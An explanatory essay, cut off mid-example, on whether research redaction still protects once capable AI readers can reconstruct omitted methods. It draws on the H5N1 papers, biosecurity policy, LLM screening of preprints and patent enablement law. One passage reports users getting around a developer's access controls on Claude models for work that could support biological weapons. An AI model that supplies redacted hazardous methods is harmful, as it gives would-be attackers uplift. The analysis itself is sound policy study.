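# How capable AI readers change what counts as a hazardous disclosure

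## Why authors withhold methods, and which reader they have in mind

Redaction, in research publishing, means reporting that something is possible while leaving out the details a reader would need to repeat it. Authors do this when they think the result is worth knowing but want to keep the method from some of the people who might read the work. Biologists have argued over whether to redact research on dangerous pathogens, most publicly in the dispute that began in 2011 over the H5N1 bird-flu papers. People who find flaws in software routinely withhold details in this way.

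*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how far large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help people with little training in biology. It found that such people, working with a model, could perform at or above expert level. The paper reports only aggregated results and leaves out any operational detail that might help someone misuse the work. But if a general-purpose model can supply the procedural know-how that beginners used to lack, it may also be able to supply the details that a careful author omits. Whether it can is an empirical question, and much of the value of redaction depends on the answer.

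Most papers omit details for reasons other than preventing misuse. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, argues that the formal structure of a paper makes the research look planned and linear and hides how messy it was. Failures also go unreported. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a finding that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from one set of US-funded experiments. Anyone who repeats published work therefore has practice at working out what is missing, and some of that skill presumably carries over to details that were deliberately redacted.

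### What makes true information hazardous

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or lets someone cause it. Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of those forms matter for redaction. A school exam can illustrate all three.

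A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the answer key to next week's exam. An idea hazard lies in a general idea without a detailed specification, such as the idea that a teacher reuses questions from old papers. A pupil who hears this still has to work through the old papers, but now knows to do so. An attention hazard lies in pointing at something already public. For example, the old papers may have sat unread in the school library for years, until pupils open them because the head teacher sent a note asking them not to.

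Redaction removes the data but leaves the idea, so it replaces a data hazard with an idea hazard. How much safer this is depends on the reader because, as Bostrom observes, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea to work out the rest. Publishing the idea may also create an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* applies that label to itself because it tells people that a barrier has come down. The researchers published it anyway, reasoning that hiding the finding would leave those who govern the technology uninformed.

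These terms alone don't determine what an author should withhold. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, but he explicitly did not estimate how common or serious those harms are. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harm.

### Redaction, delay, restricted access and silence

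Authors who want to hold something back can change a paper's content, timing or distribution. *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* divides the decision this way. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, drew these tools from a framework of June 2007. They cover dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Authors can add context or redact particular technical details. They can delay the paper until they and their advisers agree that some condition has been met. They can also give the work only to people with a need to know, or not publish it at all. The board wanted any of these restrictions to be a rare exception.

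Ways of withholding a method differ in what they give outsiders. Delay gives everyone the complete text later, and restricted access gives a few people the complete text now. Not publishing gives outsiders nothing, unless the information leaks. Redaction immediately gives everyone a permanently incomplete text, so it is the only option that gives unwanted readers a partial text to try to complete.

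Withholding methods remains a standard recommendation. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) score a project from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of harm and again for its consequences. As the risk rises, the recommendation moves from publishing normally to publishing without the hazardous part, such as the methodology or a sensitive dataset, then to sharing results only with selected people, and finally to not doing the research. In the worked example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to publication without the methodology. Redaction is therefore meant for intermediate risks, where authors see some danger but not enough to restrict who sees the results.

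In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), one participant pointed out that researchers can always revisit a decision to withhold but can never reverse an open release. When researchers publish a redacted paper, they can add the missing step later, but they cannot take back the rest. They are therefore relying on no future reader being able to work out the missing step, so an omission that stopped readers in 2019 must also stop readers in 2026.

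### From the rival physicist to the AI reader

Physicists made the earliest well-documented attempt at this kind of restraint when they tried to keep research on uranium fission from a very capable reader, Nazi Germany. Weart reconstructed the effort in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history. At the end of March 1939, a group around Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, proposed that authors still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

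There were good objections to the plan. Niels Bohr, who went along with it, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The French team under Frédéric Joliot thought others would publish even if it did not. It also thought that copies passing among four countries were unlikely to stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely knew the subject was important. The team published in April 1939, and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. A second attempt was more successful. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, began persuading American journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

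Both schemes held back whole papers. These physicists feared experts in rival laboratories, who did not need the method spelled out, so it is hard to see what else would have worked.

Redaction makes sense when the expected reader is less skilled. NSABB's tools include questions about how much technical skill misuse would take and whether the other information needed is already available. Atanda and colleagues give an example of such a reader. They recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began a biological-weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group assembled a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out the large-scale release it intended.

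Roughly, an expert can work out a step that a paper omits, and a complete beginner could not carry it out even with the full text. Redaction stops the people in between, who could follow the step but could not devise it. (Patent law's enablement requirement measures a text against a hypothetical reader of roughly this kind.) The benefit of redaction therefore depends on how many people are in this group, and AI may be shrinking it by helping them work out the missing step.

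A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text, including scientific papers, to predict how a text continues. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can repeatedly search the literature, run code, examine the results and choose its next step without a person directing each one. The term "AI reader" means either a model that reads a publication and tries to act on it or a person who does so with a model's help.

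A capable AI reader can reconstruct an omitted step in three ways. It may recall the step because something close to it appeared in its training text. It may infer the step from the rest of the paper and common practice in the field. Or it may try candidate steps and check whether they work. Checking software often only requires running the program again, while checking a step that involves a living organism usually requires a laboratory.

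Researchers already read with AI help, and people with worse intentions probably do too. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, describe AI tools that find and combine literature and help carry out methods, and a move towards agents that carry out whole projects. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study.

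Sadeghi and colleagues list shallow reasoning and plausible but incorrect output among the AI reader's weaknesses, and add that newcomers to a field may not know which questions to ask. A beginner who receives a wrong step, stated confidently, may be no better off than one who receives none, unless some test exposes the error. Lee points out that models' training data contains little about failed attempts because the literature is biased towards success.

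### Four conditions for redaction to work

The case for redaction comes down to four claims about a particular omission and a particular reader.

1. The reader cannot recover the withheld step from the rest of the text, from other publications or from a model.
2. Without that step, the reader cannot do the harmful thing.
3. The gap does not itself show the reader where to look.
4. People who need the step for protection can still get it.

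An AI reader bears most directly on the first, and the later sections test all four.

Some historical evidence suggests that readers cannot always recover what authors withhold. In 1940 an American team agreed to keep one difficult measurement secret. Later that year, able German physicists with state backing made their own measurement, got it wrong and based their plans on the error. Weart thinks publication of the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But other publications can undo an omission. In June 1940 two physicists published a result without realizing that it was the first step of an argument that a colleague elsewhere had just agreed to withhold.

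Participants at the National Academies workshop raised the general form of this problem. If one study has published how to get from A to B, and a new one will publish how to get from B to C, a reviewer has to ask whether knowing how to get from A to C is dangerous, though neither paper contains the whole route. Obscurity used to give scattered results some protection, and several participants worried that AI systems that gather dispersed content would remove it.

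The missing step may not be what stops a reader. A reader who knows another route doesn't need it, and one who lacks equipment, materials or tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that people learn by doing) would fail even with the complete text. In the second case the redacted paper leads to no harm, and it is easy to mistakenly credit the redaction.

Gaps in the literature can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The episode shows that a specialist could infer secret work from missing papers. It does not prove that secrecy backfires, as is often claimed, because National Museum of Nuclear Science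 & History's *Georgy Flerov* records that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Flyorov was already pressing for the work to resume. The gap was also easy to notice. A wartime item in TIME announced the voluntary censorship of American scientific journals and remarked on how thin they had become.

Models may be good at noticing this sort of absence. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six AI systems the same papers and asked whether certain research questions, drawn from accepted papers, were still open. When the systems judged that point separately, they identified 92% of the questions as unstudied, but their ordinary answers said so plainly for only 52%. The experiment involved no hidden results, so it does not show that a model can tell a suppressed result from one that nobody has looked for. It does suggest that models can spot what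 a literature lacks better than their ordinary answers indicate.

The last condition concerns the harm that withholding methods does to everyone else. Other scientists need methods to check results, and people who build defences need to know what they are defending against. James Diggans, of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told the National Academies workshop how a report on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders was reviewed. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have outsized influence, because authors in such a process keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. The process has no obvious step at which someone represents the defenders who will need the deleted information.

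Authors can give the full version only to those who show a need for it, but any recipient could leak it. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that once a government has information, it is very difficult to control where it goes next, even if the authors shared it only on a need-to-know basis. If a capable AI model can reconstruct the omitted step, a defender with access to that model may not have to ask for it. Omitting the step then hinders defenders less, but it also protects less, because attackers may be able to reconstruct it the same way.

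## Redaction in the gain-of-function controversies

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputes over it concern experiments that make pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to omit the methods from two papers on such experiments. It dropped the request four months later, and both papers appeared in full. The official documents from those months show how scientists and officials judged redaction when considering real manuscripts.

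### The H5N1 request

The H5N1 bird-flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. He submitted the work to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted a related study to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and the government asked its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, to assess the manuscripts.

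According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methodological and other details that would let someone with bad intentions repeat the experiments. It also recommended that the authors explain the public-health purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and passed these non-binding recommendations on to the authors and editors.

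Board members defended the request in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Their recommendation had been unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The experiments showed that it could, so governments could prepare for the possibility that such a virus would arise naturally. But the methods might help a person, an organisation or a government to make one. The board therefore thought that publishing the result without the methods would secure most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

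Redaction only works if the benefit lies mainly in the result and the danger mainly in the method, and critics denied both. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They agreed that the genetic data would help laboratories monitor circulating viruses for important changes, so redaction would remove something defenders could use. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists would have little trouble working out what was missing, because the methods weren't new.

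The participants' claim that experts could fill the gap is the closest thing in the H5N1 record to evidence on reconstruction, but it is weak. The participants had read the complete papers, and a missing step looks obvious to someone who already knows what it is. A fair test would have given the redacted versions to experts who had never seen the originals, but the WHO's report describes no such test. The claim was also about experts, whereas redaction is mostly meant to stop less skilled people. Still, if experts could fill the gap because it contained only standard techniques, as the participants said, a model trained on the literature describing those techniques might fill it too.

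### Why the board reversed itself

On March 29 and 30, 2012, the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. HHS accepted both recommendations on April 20.

NSABB now had revised and clarified versions of the papers, unpublished epidemiological data, and a classified security briefing. In the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, since the viruses they described did not seem to combine the properties that would make them most dangerous. The majority also thought the case for using the data in surveillance had become stronger, and worried about how other countries would view redaction.

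Countries where flu viruses circulate send samples to laboratories elsewhere, and under a framework that WHO members adopted in May 2011, they are supposed to share in the benefits. Both teams had received their samples through the WHO's network. The diplomatic worry was that if the United States withheld findings that could help these countries prepare for an outbreak, they might reasonably wonder why they should keep sending viruses.

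The six dissenters read Fouchier's revised paper and concluded the opposite, that it was immediately and directly enabling. They also doubted the benefit of publishing it. Viruses in nature might not evolve along the path taken in the laboratory, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. The surveillance systems of the time also could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread, so defenders could do little yet with details they might need in principle.

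I find it hard to say who was right, and the available record does not settle it.

Part of the disagreement was about what the modified viruses could do, and a clearer idea of the likely misuser would not have resolved it. The majority had not rejected redaction in principle. It said that Fouchier's paper should not add information that would bring it closer to direct misuse, and that such information would need a new review.

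Some board members also objected to how the meeting had been run. One of them, Michael Osterholm, accused NIH of slanting the agenda and of "kicking the can down the road" on the harder policy questions. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, NIH's Amy Patterson replied that members had received the draft agenda in advance, and that Osterholm was confusing a narrow task involving two manuscripts with a larger issue that needed international discussion.

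### No way to share the details

When NIH announced the original redaction request, it said the government was also building a secure way to give the omitted details to people with a legitimate need for them. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the data from flu laboratories as well as from attackers.

Participants at the WHO meeting discussed what such a system would need. Someone would have to decide who qualified, which organisation would govern access, and how to send the material securely to laboratories around the world. Someone would also have to keep it confidential afterwards and accept liability for leaks. Participants thought nobody could set this up quickly, given the complexity of national and international law. They therefore agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, though they thought a mechanism might be useful for later ones.

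Export law complicated redaction. US export rules generally exempt published information. If authors leave a method out of a paper, the method may lose that exemption, and sending it to a colleague abroad may require a licence. The US government warned in a footnote to its March 2012 policy on dual-use research that restricting publication could have consequences of this kind.

Both sides of the 12-to-6 vote called a sharing mechanism critical, and the board urged the government to build one without delay. Thirteen years later Valda Vinson, of *Science*, told the National Academies workshop on computational biology that editors still handle biosecurity cases one at a time, usually by consulting several experts, and that journals lack a good general solution. (Managed access, which gives details only to vetted applicants, has made more progress in other settings.)

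The H5N1 case is a poor test of whether redaction stops attackers, because nobody published the redacted versions. The arrangement for giving defenders the withheld details failed.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law for doing so. They turned to export controls, which the European Union applies to technology that could help someone build weapons, and required Fouchier to get a licence before sending the manuscript to a journal in the United States. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 for publishing without one. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

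The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court over the principle. EU rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier maintained that his work qualified. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, noted in an interview that Fouchier had at other times described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more applied. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, citing international obligations to stop the spread of weapons. An appeal court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds in the summer of 2015, finding that there had never been a case to decide because the centre had obtained its licence.

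The appeal produced no final ruling on whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen's impression was that scientists still assumed they had to apply, and that anyone who wanted to contest the requirement should sue before applying. A lawsuit might take years, and few researchers would hold back a paper that long.

Export control is also an odd way to regulate publications, because it depends on which country a technology is going to, and a paper on a website goes everywhere. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though readers abroad would have the text within minutes. Conference talks and emails raise the same difficulty. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details while the case was under way, but he had already presented his first results in Malta.

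### Botulinum and horsepox

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report, without the genetic sequence, of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin found in a patient. The authors had consulted several US government agencies, and the sequence was withheld because no antitoxin was known to work against the toxin. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public.

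Withholding the botulinum sequence was closer to a delay than a permanent redaction, and the condition for ending it was sensible. NSABB had tried to judge who might misuse the H5N1 papers and how soon. The botulinum researchers could instead wait for a treatment, which lowers the harm whoever the reader is. The drawback was that scientists without access to the sequence could not examine the claim that the toxin was new.

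AI readers probably weaken the case for withholding routine methods more than the case for withholding unpublished data. An expert or a model may infer a standard laboratory technique from the rest of a paper, but a sequence taken from a particular sample is much harder to infer because general knowledge of the field does not determine it.

In January 2018, by contrast, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a Canadian team that had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Critics argued that publication would make it easier to recreate the eradicated smallpox virus, and that the promise of a better vaccine did not justify the risk. The researchers and their defenders answered that specialists already knew such work was possible. The journal's committee on dual-use research reviewed the paper and judged that its benefits outweighed its risks.

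News of the result had been public since 2017, so the journal was deciding only about the details. The defenders' reply is strong for readers who already had the skill but weaker for everyone else, since knowing that experts can do something is very different from being able to do it. Participants in the 2018 debate could mostly leave aside how much an AI model would help those other readers gain that ability.

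### How the rules moved from papers to funding

After the H5N1 controversy, US policymakers increasingly tried to settle these questions before anyone did the experiment. NSABB itself had said it was a bad idea to wait for a finished manuscript before considering them. The March 2012 policy directed federal agencies to review research on 15 pathogens and toxins when it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible. If an agency found a project to be dual-use research of concern, it drew up a plan to reduce the risk. If milder measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or refuse to fund it.

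In October 2014 the government paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The flu researchers had already announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, which CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* records as lasting about a year. The federal pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that might create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the researchers would communicate their results responsibly.

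In May 2024, the government issued a policy merging the separate systems for dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, but it never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed an executive order the day before, directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. The deadline passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported that September.

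The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and came out eight days later. Its seven outcomes of concern are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to any biological agent. Listed experiments used to receive a review, but the government will now refuse to fund any that could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only might produce one of these outcomes goes to an independent review body, which must establish that it falls outside the ban.

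Reactions were mixed, even among people who wanted tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, fears it will discourage infectious-disease research in general. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

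As of early December 2026, the new system is still being phased in. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. By January 16, 2027, institutions must create their own review committees and departments must finish their implementation guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance and the review mechanisms are in place.

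Redaction has almost disappeared from the rules. The 2026 policy does not list it among the measures for reducing risk, although a project's plan may include "information sharing management" and early notice to journals. Refusing to fund an experiment prevents hazardous disclosure more reliably than redacting the paper, but it does not help an editor who receives a manuscript from a private company, another country, or a permitted project that produced an unexpected result, as Fouchier's did.

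### Who would "directly misapply" the research?

The 2012 policy defined dual-use research of concern as work whose foreseeable results, whether ideas or physical products, "could be directly misapplied" to create a significant threat. The threat had to have broad potential consequences, for instance for public health, crops or national security. Reviewers were to judge this "based on current understanding".

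The word "directly" is hard to interpret. It presumably means that few steps remain between the paper and the harm, but the number of steps depends on who is taking them, and the definition does not specify who. NSABB's older version at least included the words "by others" after "misapplied", but the 2012 policy dropped them. The 2024 policy's test was instead whether someone could misapply the research with little or no modification. This has the same problem, because a modification that is minor for one person can be impossible for another.

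The policy referred agencies to NSABB's assessment tools, which included a question about technical skill, so reviewers could choose to consider the reader. But no rule specified which reader to assume, and two careful reviewers could assume different ones without noticing.

This vagueness is defensible if reviewers use it to take new tools into account. A fixed description of the misuser would have gone out of date, probably by about 2023. But if reviewers still picture the misuser of 2012, working alone with a search engine, the standard becomes steadily less accurate even though its wording stays the same.

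If the reader instead has a capable model, more research becomes directly misusable, because the model can supply some of the intermediate steps. Taken to an extreme, this would make the definition useless, since much of ordinary microbiology might qualify. The effect is limited because the threat must still be significant and someone must still do the physical work.

NSABB's majority approved the H5N1 papers partly because it judged that they did not enable misuse in the near term. That judgment holds only for the tools available at the time. AI models improve after publication, and none of these policies provides for reviewing a published paper again when they do.

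Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disclosed five cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological-weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that serious dual-use research efforts have links to states of concern and routinely get around its access controls, but not as a sign of an imminent threat. These users seem more like experts than the less skilled readers whom redaction is meant to stop. But a company may find it easier to recognise a sustained research programme than a beginner asking scattered questions, so the cases are weak evidence of how many such beginners there are.

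The 2026 policy no longer uses the category of dual-use research of concern, and its definitions still do not describe who might misuse the research. The experts they describe are the people who predict how an experiment will turn out. Research has the potential for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would see a non-trivial likelihood of it. The negative consequences that count against a project may include an "information hazard", a term the policy does not define. Officials could therefore in principle refuse to fund an experiment because of what publishing it would let others do, but they have no stated standard for judging this.

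The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Its restrictions begin when a project proposes to make or modify the agent. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group to monitor the overlap of AI and biology rather than ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The policy does not address what AI does for readers of a published paper.

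### Screening preprints

Most of these rules apply to funding or to journals, and a biologist can avoid the journals by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much dual-use material appears on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and looked only at titles and abstracts.

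A keyword filter, built from US and international control lists, cut these to 2,361 preprints. The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned dual-use research, three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the researchers devised the other five to capture sensitive practical detail. The model scored every preprint three times with the criteria in different orders, and an average of 3 or more on any criterion counted as a flag.

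The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met a dual-use criterion, 142 met a pandemic-pathogen criterion and 53 met one of the researchers' own criteria. Some met more than one kind, and 13 met all three. The 23% rate applies to papers that the keyword filter had already selected. If the other 1,361 filtered preprints were similar, flagged papers would make up about 1% of the whole collection. This estimate is rough because the model did not score those preprints and the most recent papers may not be typical.

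Control samples suggest that the model's scores reflected real differences between papers. Papers that the filter had rejected scored close to zero on average, as did papers from a server that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. But a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the preprints that passed the filter an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model scores them.

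GPT-4.1's answers also varied across the three runs. The researchers measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By their count, only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the 0.80 needed for reliable ones. Consistency was lowest on the criteria about practical detail, which matter most for deciding whether a text would help someone act. The paper also labels some criteria differently in different places, so the results for individual categories are hard to interpret.

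Even perfect consistency would not show that the flags were correct, because no large group of human experts checked them. Abstracts also seldom contain the methods. The study shows that a cheap screen can find papers on sensitive subjects, which would help an editor decide what to read closely. As Sharma and colleagues say, it does not show that those papers would help anyone cause harm. A public list of flagged papers would also be an attention hazard, so the screen's output should go to editors.

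Journals have been slow to adapt. Their rules on AI mostly concern authors who use it to write or illustrate papers. Sharma and colleagues report that journals' dual-use policies, and bioRxiv's, have not been meaningfully updated since generative AI arrived. An earlier reporting scheme, which several journals piloted between 2017 and 2019, gave authors a free-text box for mentioning any dual-use oversight but included no question about how anyone had assessed the risk. The 2026 federal policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous gain-of-function papers. An editor could test a redaction by giving the redacted manuscript to a capable model and checking whether it recovers the omitted method, but neither the federal policy nor the dual-use policies that Sharma and colleagues describe call for this.

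## Enablement in patent law: when a text tells a skilled reader enough

Patent examiners and judges have long had to decide whether a text tells its readers enough to repeat what it describes. They want the reader to succeed, while an author who redacts a hazardous method wants some readers to fail, but both must judge which missing details a reader can supply. Patent law specifies who that reader is, which the US definitions of dual-use research never did.

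### The bargain behind a patent

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, now usually until 20 years after filing. In return, the inventor must explain publicly how to make and use it. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court traced this bargain to the Patent Act of 1790. Under that law, an inventor could get up to 14 years of exclusive rights by depositing a description that would enable "a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make the invention, which anyone was free to do once the patent expired.

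Lawyers call the modern version of this duty enablement. A patent has a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which are numbered sentences defining what the inventor may stop others from doing. Under section 112(a) of title 35 of the US Code, the specification must explain in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" how to make and use the invention, so that anyone skilled in the field can do it.

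An applicant therefore cannot announce the result and redact the method. An examiner should reject such an application, and if the patent is granted anyway, a competitor can ask a court to declare it invalid. Justice Joseph Story said in 1813 that a description too obscure to follow amounts to "defrauding the public". An inventor who wants to keep a method private can treat it as a trade secret instead, but then has no right to stop a rival who works it out independently. A researcher who redacts a method from a paper takes much the same risk that someone else will work it out.

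Some know-how stays out of patents even though inventors are also supposed to describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention. Since 2011, competitors have not been able to use an inventor's failure to do so as grounds for invalidating a US patent.

### What a patent may leave out

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) manual for examiners advises that a patent "preferably omits" what is well known in its field. The reader combines the text with that knowledge, so a patent on a new chair need not explain how to use a screwdriver.

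Two nineteenth-century cases that the Supreme Court cited in *Amgen* show how much a patent can leave for a skilled reader to work out. In 1876 the Court upheld a patent on an improved sawmill that depended on curved guides. The inventor had not specified the curve, but a good mechanic could make suitable curves using the patent and its diagram. In 1889 the Court rejected a patent on a way of shrinking coarse hair because the inventor had identified the chemicals and proportions so vaguely that a trained chemist would still have had to experiment to find them.

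Both inventors had left out something essential. The sawmill patent survived because its expected readers could supply the missing part. If mechanics had been worse at making curves, the same text would have failed. Whether a text discloses enough therefore depends partly on what its readers can already do.

Patent law judges a disclosure by what it would teach the skilled person, a hypothetical worker of ordinary ability in the field. This person knows the field's standard methods but is not a brilliant researcher. The parties to a lawsuit often disagree about what such a person would know.

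### How much experimenting is too much?

The skilled person may have to experiment a little. American courts ask whether the amount is "undue", a word that does not appear in the statute. They usually decide by weighing eight factors from *In re Wands* (1988), such as how much guidance the text gives and how predictable the field is. Jack Wands and his colleagues had applied to patent tests for hepatitis B that used a particular class of antibody. The patent office refused because it thought other people would struggle to produce suitable antibodies. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, weighed the factors and reversed the refusal.

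Much of the argument was about how to count failures. The inventors had produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the target. They fully analysed only nine, and four of those met the claims. The patent office counted four successes in 143, or 2.8%, while the inventors counted four in nine, or 44%. The court thought it harsh to count untested cell lines as failures. It added that people in this field expected to screen many candidates, so screening was routine for them.

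Judge Pauline Newman dissented on this point in *In Re Jack R. Wands*. She thought four good examples were too few to support claims to every such antibody, especially since nobody had shown that the nine were a random sample.

The inventors' first four attempts to make the cell lines produced nothing, which they said was because they were still learning the technique. The court did not count these failures against them, since the skilled person already knows the field's techniques. A patent can therefore be legally adequate even if a newcomer who followed it would fail repeatedly.

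### Amgen and the full scope of a claim

*Amgen* concerned antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its effect. Amgen had identified 26 of them by their exact sequence, but its patents claimed every antibody that attached to the right part of the protein and blocked it, possibly millions. Amgen offered two methods for finding the rest. One was to generate many antibodies and test which worked, and the other was to make small changes to an antibody known to work and test the result.

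The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid. It called the two methods "research assignments" because scientists following them would still have to find out which antibodies worked. A specification must enable the full scope of its claims, so an inventor who claims more must enable more. But an inventor need not describe every version. A few examples may be enough if the text also identifies a quality that makes the whole class suitable.

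The Court borrowed an analogy from a group of law professors, in which a lock has 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions. An inventor finds 26 combinations that open it, then claims every combination that does, and advises everyone else to try combinations at random and write down the ones that work. People who followed this advice would eventually find more working combinations, but the inventor would have taught them no method beyond trial and error.

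*Amgen* did not replace the *Wands* factors. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) tell staff how to apply the decision, and Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Enablement Guidelines After Amgen v. Sanofi* notes that the USPTO will keep using the factors to decide whether the experimentation is reasonable.

European law applies a similar test. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. European lawyers call this sufficiency. The reader may use common general knowledge and some trial and error, as long as the effort is not an undue burden. Breadth also matters in European law. In *Regeneron v Kymab* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held a patent on genetically modified mice invalid because, when the inventors applied, skilled readers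 could make only some of the mice it covered.

### A loaf of bread under the Wands factors

An invented example shows what a model could change. Suppose a baker applies for a patent on a gluten-free loaf that stays soft for a week. The baker lists every ingredient and quantity but, to keep the process secret, says only to let the dough rise and bake it "under suitable conditions". Under the usual conditions, the loaf comes out hard and dense.

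Suppose the skilled person develops products for a commercial bakery and has to choose among five rising times, five oven temperatures, four baking times and two ways of cooling the loaf. That makes 200 combinations, and each takes a week to test because the loaf has to stay soft that long. Now suppose this person asks a language model to compare the recipe with published work on similar doughs, and the model proposes eight combinations, one of which works.

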